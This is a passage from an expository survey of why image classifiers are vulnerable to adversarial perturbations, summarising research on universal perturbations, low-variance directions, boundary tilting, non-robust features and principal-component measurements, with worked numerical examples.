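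With 64 images, the best layers gave fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50, measured on 50,000 ImageNet images. Sixteen images were enough for 56% on VGG-19. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs about 3,000 images to reach 60%. When Khrulkov and Oseledets ran it on 128 images, it took about 10 minutes and reached roughly 20%, while their own method reached about 60% in a minute from 32 images. The older algorithm is still stronger with more data, reaching about 78% on both VGG networks with 10,000 images and the same perturbation budget.

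The fact that 16 images suffice is further evidence that inputs share harmful directions, because a direction peculiar to those images would not work on 50,000 others. It is less clear why disturbing a hidden layer changes the label. The size of the disturbance does not predict the fooling rate well. Of the four VGG-19 layers that Khrulkov and Oseledets report, the one with the smallest singular value (785) gave the highest fooling rate, 60%, and the one with the largest (3,064) gave 52%. Layers near the input tended to work best, and the perturbations made from them resemble patterns of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of different designs all learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise disrupts them all. This is supported by the fact that the VGG-19 perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, while the perturbation made for VGG-16 itself fooled it on 52%.

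### Subspaces that hold most gradients

In the published version of their paper, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, state what a subspace must satisfy for an attacker to succeed within it. Take a two-label classifier with score f, and let u(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ be the direction of the input gradient. A subspace V with projection P is adversarially (α, τ)-viable if

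Pr(‖P u(x)‖ ≥ α) ≥ 1 − τ,

where x ranges over the inputs with a positive score. In other words, V holds at least a fraction α of the gradient's length for all but a share τ of these inputs. The whole input space is (1, 0)-viable, and so is the span of all the gradients. A random subspace is viable too, with α slightly below √(k/d).

Their Theorem 1 concerns subspaces computed from the gradients. Let Σ be the average of u(x)u(x)ᵀ over the inputs, and let s_k be the sum of its k largest eigenvalues. All the eigenvalues together add up to 1. For any α below √s_k, the span of the top k eigenvectors is (α, τ)-viable with

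τ = (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²).

To prove this, let r be the share of inputs whose projected gradient direction, P u(x), has length at least α. The squared length ‖P u(x)‖² averages s_k over all inputs. It is at most 1 for the share r and below α² for the rest, so s_k ≤ r + (1 − r)α². Solving for r gives r ≥ (s_k − α²)/(1 − α²), where the right side equals 1 − τ.

Suppose a classifier has 3,072 inputs and its top ten eigenvalues add up to 0.9. With α = 0.5, τ is 0.1/0.75, or about 0.133. For at least 86.7% of inputs, the gradient's projection onto those ten directions is at least half as long as the gradient itself. Its projection onto ten random directions would typically be about 6% as long. If the score were linear around each input, an attacker confined to the top ten directions could fool the classifier on those inputs with perturbations at most twice as long as an unrestricted attacker would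 need.

For non-linear classifiers, Dohmatob and colleagues derive similar lower bounds on the fooling rate. These bounds are lower when the gradient can turn further within the perturbation budget or is weak at more inputs. They prove that the required conditions hold for wide networks with random hidden weights and for two-layer networks whose weights hardly move during training. They do not prove this for fully trained networks, but in their experiments the fooling rates stayed above the predicted bounds for a small convolutional network on MNIST and a residual network on CIFAR-10.

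The paper calls Σ a covariance matrix, and in the experiments the mean gradient direction is subtracted before Σ is computed. The equality in the proof holds only without this subtraction. In a linear classifier, all gradients are identical, so their covariance is zero even though they all lie along one direction. The theorem remains true for the covariance, because subtracting the mean can only lower s_k, but the guarantee may become much weaker.

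The experiments also support the theorem less directly than Dohmatob and colleagues suggest. They found one eigenvalue much larger than the others and concluded that its eigenvector alone spans a viable subspace. But the theorem gives a strong guarantee only if that eigenvalue is close to 1, however small the others are. If it were 0.2 and the others tiny, the theorem with α = 0.3 would cover only 12% of inputs. The fooling rate along this eigenvector rose rapidly with the budget, which is better evidence.

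A viable subspace also does not always contain a universal perturbation, because the attacker in these results may choose a different vector from V for each input. Even when V is a line, the attacker may choose between v and −v. If half of the gradients point along v and half along −v, the line is (1, 0)-viable, but a small fixed step along it moves only half of the inputs towards the boundary.

### Compressible networks

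How strongly the gradients concentrate depends partly on how the network was trained. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, 2025) studied networks in which a few neurons or singular values account for most of each weight matrix. Engineers value such networks because deleting the other neurons or singular values reduces accuracy only slightly.

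If the first layer's weight matrix W has singular values σᵢ with input directions vᵢ and output directions uᵢ, a perturbation a changes the layer's output, before any non-linearity, by

Wa = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ·a) uᵢ.

The layer stretches the component of a along v₁ by σ₁. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared weights, so if that sum is fixed, making some singular values larger makes others smaller. In a matrix with 400 equal singular values, each is one twentieth of the square root of the sum. If one singular value accounted for nearly all of the sum, the layer would stretch vectors along its direction almost 20 times as much. v₁ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

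Barsbey and colleagues measured whether attacks use these directions with the cosine

ρᵢ = vᵢ·a/‖a‖₂,

whose absolute value they take as the strength of alignment. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks with one hidden layer of 400 units, one of them with a penalty on the sum of the singular values, which pushes the weights towards a few dominant directions. They then plotted the alignment of 100 adversarial perturbations with the 20 strongest directions. In the ordinary network the attacks used all 20, but in the compressible one they concentrated on a few. In one example, projected gradient descent settled on the strongest direction within six steps. An attack that saw only the logits needed about 200 steps to find the vulnerable directions.

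These plots come from small networks, and Barsbey and colleagues give no average cosines. But their experiments on universal perturbations support the same explanation. When they made a fully connected network more compressible while keeping the overall size of its weights fixed, it became more vulnerable to both ordinary and universal attacks. When they enlarged the weights without making them more compressible, only ordinary attacks became more effective. A residual network behaved the same way.

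Robustness can fall sharply even when accuracy hardly changes. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image classifier, on photographs of house numbers while pushing it to rely on a few dominant neurons. As they increased this pressure, its accuracy under attack fell from 38.4% to 8.3%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 88.9% to 87.5%. Depending on fewer directions therefore does not necessarily make a network harder to fool. However, training selects the dominant directions in these networks, so they are not random.

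### Filtering out the shared directions

If many inputs share their harmful directions, *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* recommends suppressing the shared subspace as a defence, possibly by adding a penalty during training. Saumya Jetley, Nicholas Lord and Philip Torr object in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that networks also use these directions to classify ordinary images.

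For each class, they took images that the network assigned to other classes and moved each one to the boundary with the chosen class. They averaged the Hessians of the logit difference at these boundary points and used the eigenvectors of the average as directions associated with that class. They then stepped along each direction from many different images and recorded the logits. Along the most positively curved direction, the logit of the chosen class rose above all the others, whether the steps were positive or negative. Negatively curved directions had the opposite effect and moved images out of the class.

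In one CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint diamond pattern to an image of a deer caused the network to classify it as a frog, and the pattern had much the same effect on other images. A second pattern caused it to classify frogs as other classes. The logit was approximately the sum of one part that depended only on the image's component along the harmful direction and another that depended on the rest of the image. That component therefore acts almost as a separate feature, although the patterns have no visible connection to frogs.

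Jetley, Lord and Torr conclude that suppressing a network's response to these directions must lower its accuracy. They point to an earlier defence that suppressed the internal features attacks changed most, which made the network more robust but less accurate. The conclusion applies most clearly to a network that has already been trained. The task may not require a direction that this network uses, and a new network trained without it might learn to rely on others.

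The same difficulty affects any filter in front of a classifier. A linear filter removes the same directions from the image as from the perturbation, and the attacker can still use any direction the filter keeps. In a two-label linear classifier, a filter that removes the direction w removes all the harm, but it also gives every image the same score. A non-linear filter could treat small and large components differently, but it too receives only the sum x + δ, not x separately.

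Filtering out some directions improves robustness more, for the same loss of score, than filtering out others. Suppose one class lies at (3, 0.1) and the other at (−3, −0.1), and a linear classifier gives the two coordinates weights of 1 and 10. The first class scores 3 + 1 = 4, and its margin distance is 4/√101, or about 0.4. If a filter drops the second coordinate, the score falls by a quarter to 3, but the margin distance rises to 3, so fooling the classifier takes a perturbation more than seven times as large. The gain is this large because the second coordinate had a large weight but carried little information about the class. A filter has to pick out such directions to gain this much, and a random subspace can do that only by chance.

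## Why sensitivity may grow where the data vary little

Training can put large weights on directions in which the data vary little, even when those directions carry no information about the class. These weights hardly affect the scores of ordinary inputs, but they let an attacker move an input across the decision boundary with a small perturbation.

### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and inputs with label y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. For a linear classifier with weights w and no constant term, the score w·x has mean y(w·μ) and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). Its accuracy is therefore

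Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is highest when w is a multiple of Σ⁻¹μ. If the features vary independently within each class, feature i gets the weight μᵢ/σᵢ², so halving its standard deviation quadruples its weight.

If μ = (2, 0.2) and the standard deviations are 2 and 0.05, the best weights are (0.5, 80). They give 99.998% accuracy, but the mean distance to the boundary is only about 0.21. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 84% accurate, with a mean distance of 2. Adversarial perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5 reduce the first classifier's accuracy to almost zero, but the second's only to 77%.

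The second feature gets its large weight because its mean is four standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the first feature. Low variance alone would not produce a large weight, because the ideal weight would be zero if the two classes had the same mean along that feature.

A classifier that estimates μ from data can still give weight to a useless feature. Suppose the second feature is unrelated to the class and has a standard deviation of 0.001. In 10,000 examples, chance alone typically makes its estimated mean about 0.001/√10,000, or 0.00001. Dividing by the variance, 0.000001, gives a weight of about 10. Accuracy stays at 84%, because this weight adds almost nothing to the variation in the score, but the mean distance to the boundary falls from 2 to 0.1.

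### Regularisation and early stopping

A penalty on large weights counteracts this. If training minimises the expected value of (y − w·x)² plus λ‖w‖², the solution is a multiple of (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty acts like adding λ to the variance of every feature, which matters most where the variance is small. In the first example, λ = 0.1 raises the first variance from 4 to 4.1 and the second from 0.0025 to 0.1025, so the second feature loses nearly all of its advantage.

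Stopping early has a similar effect if gradient descent starts from zero weights. The first step points along μ, which lies mostly along the first feature. Each later step reduces the error in the weights along each eigenvector of Σ + μμᵀ by a fraction proportional to its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are 8.02 and 0.022, so the classifier learns to use the first feature within a few steps but needs hundreds more to rely mainly on the second. The table compares the two methods, with gradient steps of size 0.1 on half the expected squared error.

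| Training | Second weight ÷ first | Accuracy | Mean distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, run to the end | 160 | 99.998% | 0.21 |
| λ = 0.01 | 32 | 99.95% | 0.26 |
| λ = 0.1 | 4 | 91.8% | 0.68 |
| λ = 1 | 0.5 | 85.3% | 1.88 |
| Stop after 1,000 steps | 78 | 99.997% | 0.23 |
| Stop after 100 steps | 4.4 | 92.4% | 0.64 |
| Stop after 10 steps | 0.45 | 85.2% | 1.90 |

Attackers who tamper with the training data can also exploit low-variance directions. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who add a fixed pattern to some training examples and change their labels, so that adding the pattern to later inputs changes the classifier's answer. For regularised linear classifiers with squared loss, the paper proves that the most damaging pattern lies along the direction in which the data vary least. Although this is a different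 kind of attack, it also relies on the classifier putting weight on directions where that weight has little effect on its output for ordinary data.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe the trade between accuracy and distance as a rotation of the decision boundary. Their reference point is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer mean, so its weight vector points from one class mean to the other. Another classifier's weight vector makes some angle θ with this line. When the classes have equally many examples, the mean distance to the boundary is

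½‖j − i‖ cos θ,

where i and j are the class means, as Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show. In the Gaussian example, the best weights make an angle of about 84° with the line between the means, which is why the distance falls from 2.01 to 0.21.

Tilting the boundary towards a direction of low variance changes few labels. In a calculation by Tanay and Griffin, the data are Gaussian with variance 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Rotating the weight vector from 9° to 81° towards the second direction changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the variance in the second direction were zero, the rotation would change no labels, but it would still reduce every input's distance to the boundary to less than a sixth of what it was.

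Some tilting improves accuracy, as in the first Gaussian example. Tilting past the angle of the most accurate classifier only makes the classifier more fragile. The useless feature with a standard deviation of 0.001 causes this excess tilting. Tanay and Griffin attribute it to overfitting and suspect that it also explains the fragility of deep networks.

They tested the overfitting explanation with linear support vector machines, which choose a boundary with a wide gap between the classes. In an artificial task, the left half of every image was random noise and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. With regularisation, the weight vector stayed within 3° of the line between the class means. Without it, the classifier fitted every noisy training image, its weight vector tilted 87°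 from that line, and almost invisible perturbations could fool it.

On MNIST images of 3s and 7s, the tilt grew from about 4° under the strongest regularisation to 83° under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, where the classifier used each group of principal components roughly in proportion to how much the data varied along it. Low-variance components dominated only when regularisation was too weak and test error rose. For these digits, most of the extra sensitivity did not improve accuracy, unlike in the Gaussian example.

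Regularisation gives this protection only if the penalty measures distance in the same way as the attacker. Tanay and Griffin also whitened the data before training, a common step that rescales the principal components to equal variance. A small weight on a rescaled component can correspond to a huge weight on the original pixels. The test error was only 1.5%, but a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change the classifier's label. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified those traces.

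These results also led Tanay and Griffin to criticise the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. A perturbation's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. When they enlarged the digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, the classifier's error stayed at 2.7%, and the ℓ2 perturbation size needed to fool it on 99% of the images rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the ℓ2 norm of the images. Increasing the dimension alone therefore did not make this linear classifier more fragile relative to the size of its inputs.

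The evidence for neural networks is weaker. In their later paper, Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits with weak and strong ℓ2 regularisation. Strong regularisation reduced test error from 1.6% to 1.2% and increased the size of the perturbations needed to fool the network. But they report that the benefit seems to fade as networks become more non-linear. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt towards low-variance directions.

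### Features that predict well but change easily

Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because a fragile feature may be a real guide to the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature f useful if E[y f(x)] is positive, where E denotes the average over the data and f has mean zero and variance one. The feature is robustly useful if

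E[ min over allowed δ of y f(x + δ) ]

is also positive. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust.

In the first Gaussian example, the first feature has a usefulness of 0.71 and the second has 0.97. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can reduce the first feature's usefulness to 0.53 and the second's to −1.46, so the second is non-robust. Ordinary training still favours the second feature because it rewards usefulness.

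Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two Gaussian classes. They attribute the vulnerability to a mismatch between the geometry of the data and that of the allowed perturbations, and find that robust training combines the two geometries. The example has a simple version of this result. Under an ℓ2 budget ε, the most accurate classifier maximises

(w·μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw).

As long as the budget ε is smaller than the length of μ, the solution is a multiple of (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ, where the constant c depends on ε. Σ describes the data, and the identity matrix I reflects the attacker's ability to move equally far in every direction. For ε = 0.5, c is about 1.2, and the resulting classifier is 85% accurate without an attack and 78% accurate under one. In this model, preparing for an ℓ2 attacker has the same effect as a suitably chosen ℓ2 penalty.

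Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations of real images contain information about classes. They chose a new label for each training image, often at random, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that label. They then trained another network on the altered images with the new labels. Nearly every image looked mislabelled to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary test images well. When the labels were random, it could only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

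In a second experiment, they built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their network was only 2.0% accurate against perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They conclude that the supposedly robust images still contain non-robust features. Neither experiment measured whether those features lie in directions of low variance, so the Gaussian model is only a possible explanation for them.

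Some perturbations do not use shared features. For each successful perturbation, Crawford and colleagues checked whether it also changed the average output of four networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. If the average barely changed, they classed the perturbation as a bug of the attacked network. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful perturbations when only small perturbations were allowed, but non-robust features accounted for most of them when larger ones were allowed.

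Ordinary perturbations still produced the attacker's chosen label 95.1% of the time after the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Perturbations designed not to transfer to other networks produced the chosen label only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network returned to the original label. A perturbation can therefore succeed by exploiting either a pattern common to many networks or a peculiarity of one network's weights.

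### Weights that training never changes

Random starting weights can make a neural network accidentally sensitive even to directions in which the data do not vary at all. The network starts with random weights in every direction, and fitting the data does not require removing them from these. The linear classifiers on MNIST never tilted towards such directions, because overfitting needs at least some variation to fit.

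Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse a network with m hidden units,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x),

whose sign gives the label. The entries of each wᵢ start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d. The output weights uᵢ are ±1/√m and stay fixed. All the training data lie in a subspace of dimension d − g, which leaves g unused dimensions.

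When gradient descent trains on an input x, it changes each wᵢ by a multiple of x. Every update therefore lies in the data subspace, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on the output for inputs in the subspace, so it doesn't affect the training loss or the test accuracy, but it can affect the output when a perturbation moves the input out of the subspace.

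At an input x₀ in the subspace, let k be the number of active hidden units, those with wᵢ·x₀ ≥ 0. The perpendicular part of the network's gradient is the sum of the perpendicular parts of those k weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. Each of its g coordinates has variance k/(md), so its expected squared length is kg/(md). The first theorem of Melamed and colleagues states that its length is at least

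√(kg/(2md))

with probability at least 1 − exp(−g/16). For d = 3,072, g = 2,972 and half the units active, that is about 0.49. The bound does not depend on how many training examples there are or how long training lasts.

A large gradient does not guarantee that a small perturbation succeeds, because units may switch on or off along the way. Their second theorem proves that a perturbation perpendicular to the data can change the label, with a length of at most

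8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/g),

where k′ counts the active units whose output weights have the opposite sign to N(x₀). The perturbation's direction is the same for all inputs with the same predicted label, and the reverse for inputs with the other label. Every input in the subspace therefore shares one harmful line, although the unused space may have thousands of dimensions.

The number of unused dimensions enters through the factor √(d/g), which is 10 if only 1% of the dimensions are unused, 2 if a quarter are, and 1.4 if half are. Further unused dimensions therefore make little difference. If each input coordinate has a typical size of 1, inputs have lengths of around √d. The network's outputs at the training points nearest the boundary grow much more slowly with d, so the perturbation becomes small relative to the input in high dimensions.

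The guarantee is weak for networks of practical size. The proof requires g to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden units with the numbers above. If a quarter of the units count towards k′ and N(x₀) = 1, the bound on the perturbation's length is 46, compared with an input length of about 55. The gradient suggests that a perturbation of length 1 or 2 could be enough, so the constants are probably loose, but the theorem does not prove that such a short perturbation is enough.

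Starting with smaller weights or adding ℓ2 regularisation shrinks the leftover weights. If the starting weights have standard deviation β instead of 1/√d, the perpendicular gradient is at most β√(2kg/m) with the same probability as before. Choosing β = 1/(d√2) limits this gradient to 1/√d, or 0.018 for d = 3,072, and the perturbations needed outside the subspace are then about as long as the inputs. ℓ2 regularisation multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ the penalty strength. With ηλ = 0.0001, about 43,600 steps give the same limit on the gradient.

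Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy, smaller starting weights in the first layer, on three-layer networks. They used points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and MNIST images reduced to 32 principal components. The smaller weights made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted perturbations and with perturbations outside the data subspace, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace, as the theory would suggest.

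Full-size images vary at least slightly in most directions, so training does not leave many weights exactly unchanged. But it changes them slowly where the variance is low, so random starting values may persist for a long time. In the Gaussian example, stopping early kept the second weight small because the weights started at zero. In a network that starts with large random weights, stopping early can instead leave them large in the low-variance directions.

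Leftover weights cannot explain perturbations that fool many networks. Two networks with independent starting weights have almost perpendicular leftover parts, so a perturbation that exploits one network's leftover part should have little effect on the other network. Leftover weights better explain the bugs that Crawford and colleagues found at small budgets, although nobody has shown that those bugs come from leftover weights.

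### Counting the unused dimensions

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a geometric argument that does not depend on a particular network. It applies when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. The manifold's codimension is the number of input dimensions minus the manifold's own dimension. When the codimension is high, an attacker can leave the manifold in many directions. A decision boundary can separate the classes well on the manifold but misclassify points just off it, because the training data do not determine the boundary there.

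The argument shows that there is room for adversarial perturbations, but not that a trained network will be sensitive to them. A linear classifier whose weight vector lies in the data subspace, for example, is insensitive to perturbations orthogonal to that subspace, however high the codimension. The argument also doesn't show how many directions will be harmful. Melamed and colleagues' theorem requires only one line of harmful perturbations.

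Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, derive perturbation sizes from the gap g between the ambient dimension and the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data vary locally. They object that leftover starting weights matter only when training is incomplete. If gradient descent on the logistic loss continues indefinitely after fitting all the training data, the learned weights grow without limit while the leftover part stays the same size and eventually becomes negligible, although real training always stops after a finite time.

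Their own explanation applies even when training has converged. Each class consists of several clusters, all with the same intrinsic dimension r. Each cluster has its own random shift, which moves all its points together, partly in directions in which they do not vary. The network can use these fixed shifts to identify the cluster, and an attacker can imitate them. This is closer to the first Gaussian example than to Melamed and colleagues' mechanism, because the fragile directions carry information about the class.

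For K clusters whose shifts have variance τ² in each coordinate, the theorem gives these upper bounds on the ℓ2 length of a successful perturbation, up to constants:

- off the manifold: r/(cτ√(Kg));
- on the manifold: √r/(c√(K(2 + τ²))).

Here c is the fraction of clusters in the smaller class. The first bound falls as the gap grows if r and τ are fixed. However, the assumptions limit τ² to at most order r/d. At that limit, the bound becomes √(r/K)·√(d/g)/c, which depends on the number of unused dimensions in the same way as Melamed and colleagues' result. When most dimensions are unused, this bound is of the same order as the on-manifold bound.

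The difference is greater for the ℓ∞ norm. As the gap grows, an off-manifold perturbation can spread over more coordinates, so its bound tends to zero, while the on-manifold bound in the theorem does not. But in a simulation that spread the manifold's own directions over all coordinates, the ℓ∞ size of on-manifold attacks also approached zero. Part of the apparent advantage of leaving the manifold therefore depends on how the manifold is oriented relative to the pixel axes.

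To test the effect of unused dimensions, Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST images, which leaves all distances between images unchanged. As the border grew, the size of the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network fell, then levelled off. The experiment does not isolate the mechanism they propose, because the border is identical in every image and so contains no shifts that distinguish clusters. It also does not isolate the effect of leftover weights, because a convolutional network applies the same trained filters to the border as to the digit.

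They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches at resolutions of 64×64, 128×128 and 320×320. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed, but networks trained at higher resolutions were more vulnerable under the same ℓ∞ budget. This differs from Tanay and Griffin's result for enlarged digits, where the per-pixel change needed to fool a linear classifier stayed about the same. The effect of resolution therefore seems to depend on the classifier and the images, not only on the number of pixels.

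### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Directions outside the data cannot explain every adversarial perturbation. Haldar and colleagues' theorem also guarantees successful perturbations along the manifold, and Melamed and colleagues' attacks within the data subspace fooled their networks. Haldar and colleagues regard on-manifold attacks as natural ones that would tend to mislead a person too, but their bound allows for some that might not. The cluster centres are nearly perpendicular and about √(2r) apart, while the perturbation's length is of order √(r/K)/c. With many clusters, that may be far too short to reach a cluster of the other class.

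In their simulations, unrestricted attacks shifted towards off-manifold directions as the ambient dimension grew. The evidence is therefore consistent with adversarial perturbations tending to lie along directions in which the data vary little, but not with their always leaving the manifold. Removing the off-manifold directions would not prevent on-manifold attacks.

### Errors from misaligned weights

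A perturbation δ may cross a classifier's boundary because it changes the evidence for the true label, or because the classifier uses the wrong weights. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) separate these cases for linear classifiers in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. Suppose the probability of each label depends on a true score w*·x, while the classifier uses learned weights ŵ. An attack is consistent if it changes the classifier's label but not the true score, so δ must be perpendicular to w*.

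Only the part of ŵ perpendicular to w*, written ŵ⊥, can respond to such a perturbation. With an ℓ2 budget ε, a consistent attack on x exists if and only if

ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|.

If φ is the angle between ŵ and w*, then ‖ŵ⊥‖ = ‖ŵ‖ sin φ, and the shortest consistent perturbation has length m/sin φ, where m is the margin distance. At φ = 30°, it is twice as long as the shortest unrestricted perturbation. At φ = 0, no consistent perturbation exists.

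Misalignment is most likely to persist where the data vary little, because it causes few ordinary errors there. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and only the first feature, which has a standard deviation of 2, affects the label. A classifier gives this feature the correct weight of 0.5 but also gives an irrelevant second feature a weight of 10. If the second feature has a standard deviation of 0.001, the classifier mislabels only 0.3% of inputs, but a consistent attack with a budget of 0.1 can change its answer on 68%. If the second feature's standard deviation were 2, the same attack would work on only 4% of inputs, but the classifier would mislabel 48%, and those errors would provide a strong training signal to correct the second weight.

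Vilucchio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for data whose variance falls as a power law from one principal component to the next. Misaligned weights on the low-variance components leave the classifier more vulnerable than misaligned weights on the leading ones. With more data, the misalignment shrinks, and error falls faster under consistent attacks than under unrestricted ones. But if the true weights can take continuous values and the number of examples is a fixed multiple of the dimension, even the best possible estimator remains slightly misaligned.

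The first Gaussian example gives a different result, because the true probability of each label there depends on the score μᵀΣ⁻¹x, which has the same weights as the most accurate classifier. No consistent attack on that classifier exists. An ℓ2 perturbation of about 0.21 is typically enough to change the classifier's label, but it also changes which label is more probable under the data distribution. The perturbation would still look like an ordinary adversarial example to a person who cannot see the second feature.

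## Principal components and spatial frequencies: what the measurements show

The Gaussian example suggests that adversarial perturbations favour directions in which the data vary little. Splitting a perturbation into its parts along the principal components should show whether they do. The coefficient along each component is the perturbation's dot product with that component, and the squared coefficients add up to the perturbation's energy, or squared length.

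### Excess weight on the last components

An early measurement seemed to confirm the prediction. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) whitened each image, so that the data had equal variance along every principal component, and measured the spread of the coefficients on the last components (on CIFAR-10, for example, from the 2,500th of 3,072 onwards). The spread was usually much larger in adversarial images than in clean ones. For single steps of the fast gradient sign method, it separated the two perfectly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For iterative attacks, a random adversarial image had a larger spread than a random clean one 100%, 92.8% and 92.4% of the time on the three datasets, respectively.

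Whitening makes this test very sensitive to low-variance components. If a perturbation has the same coefficient along two components, and the data have a standard deviation of 1 along the first and 0.001 along the second, whitening makes the second coefficient a thousand times larger than the first. The result therefore shows that perturbations are large along the last components compared with the data, but a perturbation spread evenly over all components would produce the same result.

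Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the comparison using the adversarial examples they could find closest to the original images in ℓ2 distance. On MNIST, they too found a large difference on the last components, but traced it to the border of the images. Border pixels are almost always zero in real digits, so the last 74 components, which lie mostly on the border, account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Attacks usually make some border pixels slightly positive. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images.

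Carlini and Wagner also showed that an attacker could avoid the last components altogether. They generated MNIST adversarial examples that changed only the first k components, and the detector missed them. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried to generate adversarial images with a normal spread of whitened coefficients, but failed for every MNIST digit and for 92% of CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, therefore, such images existed but their search had not found them.

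The two papers' results on CIFAR-10 still conflict. One likely reason is that their perturbations differed in size. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a fast gradient sign step of 10/255, which has an ℓ2 length of about 2.2 on CIFAR-10, while Carlini and Wagner needed an average length of only 0.17 to fool an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner also compared average coefficients without whitening them, which makes small changes on the last components much harder to see.

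### The share of each component

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, measured the perturbation itself rather than the perturbed image. The experiment used convolutional networks trained on four tasks: CIFAR-10 with augmentation (random alterations of the training images), CIFAR-10 without it, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and CINIC-10 (a larger set with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10). For each task, Mouton took the networks with the best, median and worst test accuracy and used a modified DeepFool to find short perturbations that moved 10,000 images to the decision boundary.

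Mouton divided the components into three groups. The top components, which explain 70% of the variance in the data, held less than about 1% of the perturbations. The middle components, which explain the next 29%, had the largest shares per component. The lowest components, which explain the last 1%, each held a small share, but together they held 40% to 80% of the perturbations, depending on the task and network. The pattern was similar for most networks, although the worst network differed somewhat from the other two on three of the four tasks.

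To interpret these shares, we need the number of components in each group. Suppose the top group has 12 components, the middle group 660 and the lowest group 2,400. A perturbation with equal coefficients along all 3,072 components would have 0.4% of its total in the top group, 21% in the middle and 78% in the lowest. With group sizes like these, we could not conclude from a share below 1% in the top group that perturbations avoid it, or from a share of 40–80% in the lowest that they favour it. The clearest departure from an even spread is the peak in the middle.

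Mouton's method of computing the shares also favours the lowest group. The shares sum the absolute values of the coefficients, whereas energy sums their squares, so many small coefficients count for more in the shares. Mouton also divided each perturbation's coefficients by the largest of them before summing over all images. A perturbation along a single component then adds 1 to the total, while one spread evenly over 3,072 components adds 3,072, so widely spread perturbations dominate the result.

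Another of Mouton's experiments confined the search to ten consecutive components at a time. Beyond about the thousandth component, it was difficult to reach the decision boundary without leaving the valid pixel range. So a few low-variance components were not enough for a short attack, even though low-variance components as a group hold a large share of unrestricted perturbations.

Mouton suggests that the similar distributions for different networks help explain why perturbations transfer between them. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because two perturbations can both lie mostly in the same several hundred components and still be perpendicular.

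### Why high variance means low frequency

The principal components of natural images, ordered from most to least variance, tend to go from low to high spatial frequency. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times it alternates between light and dark across the image, so a gradual change from a bright sky to dark ground has a low frequency and fine texture has a high one. Low frequencies have more variance because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. For example, if two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance is 1.9 along the direction that brightens both, (1, 1)/√2, and only 0.1 along the direction that brightens one and darkens the other, (1, −1)/√2.

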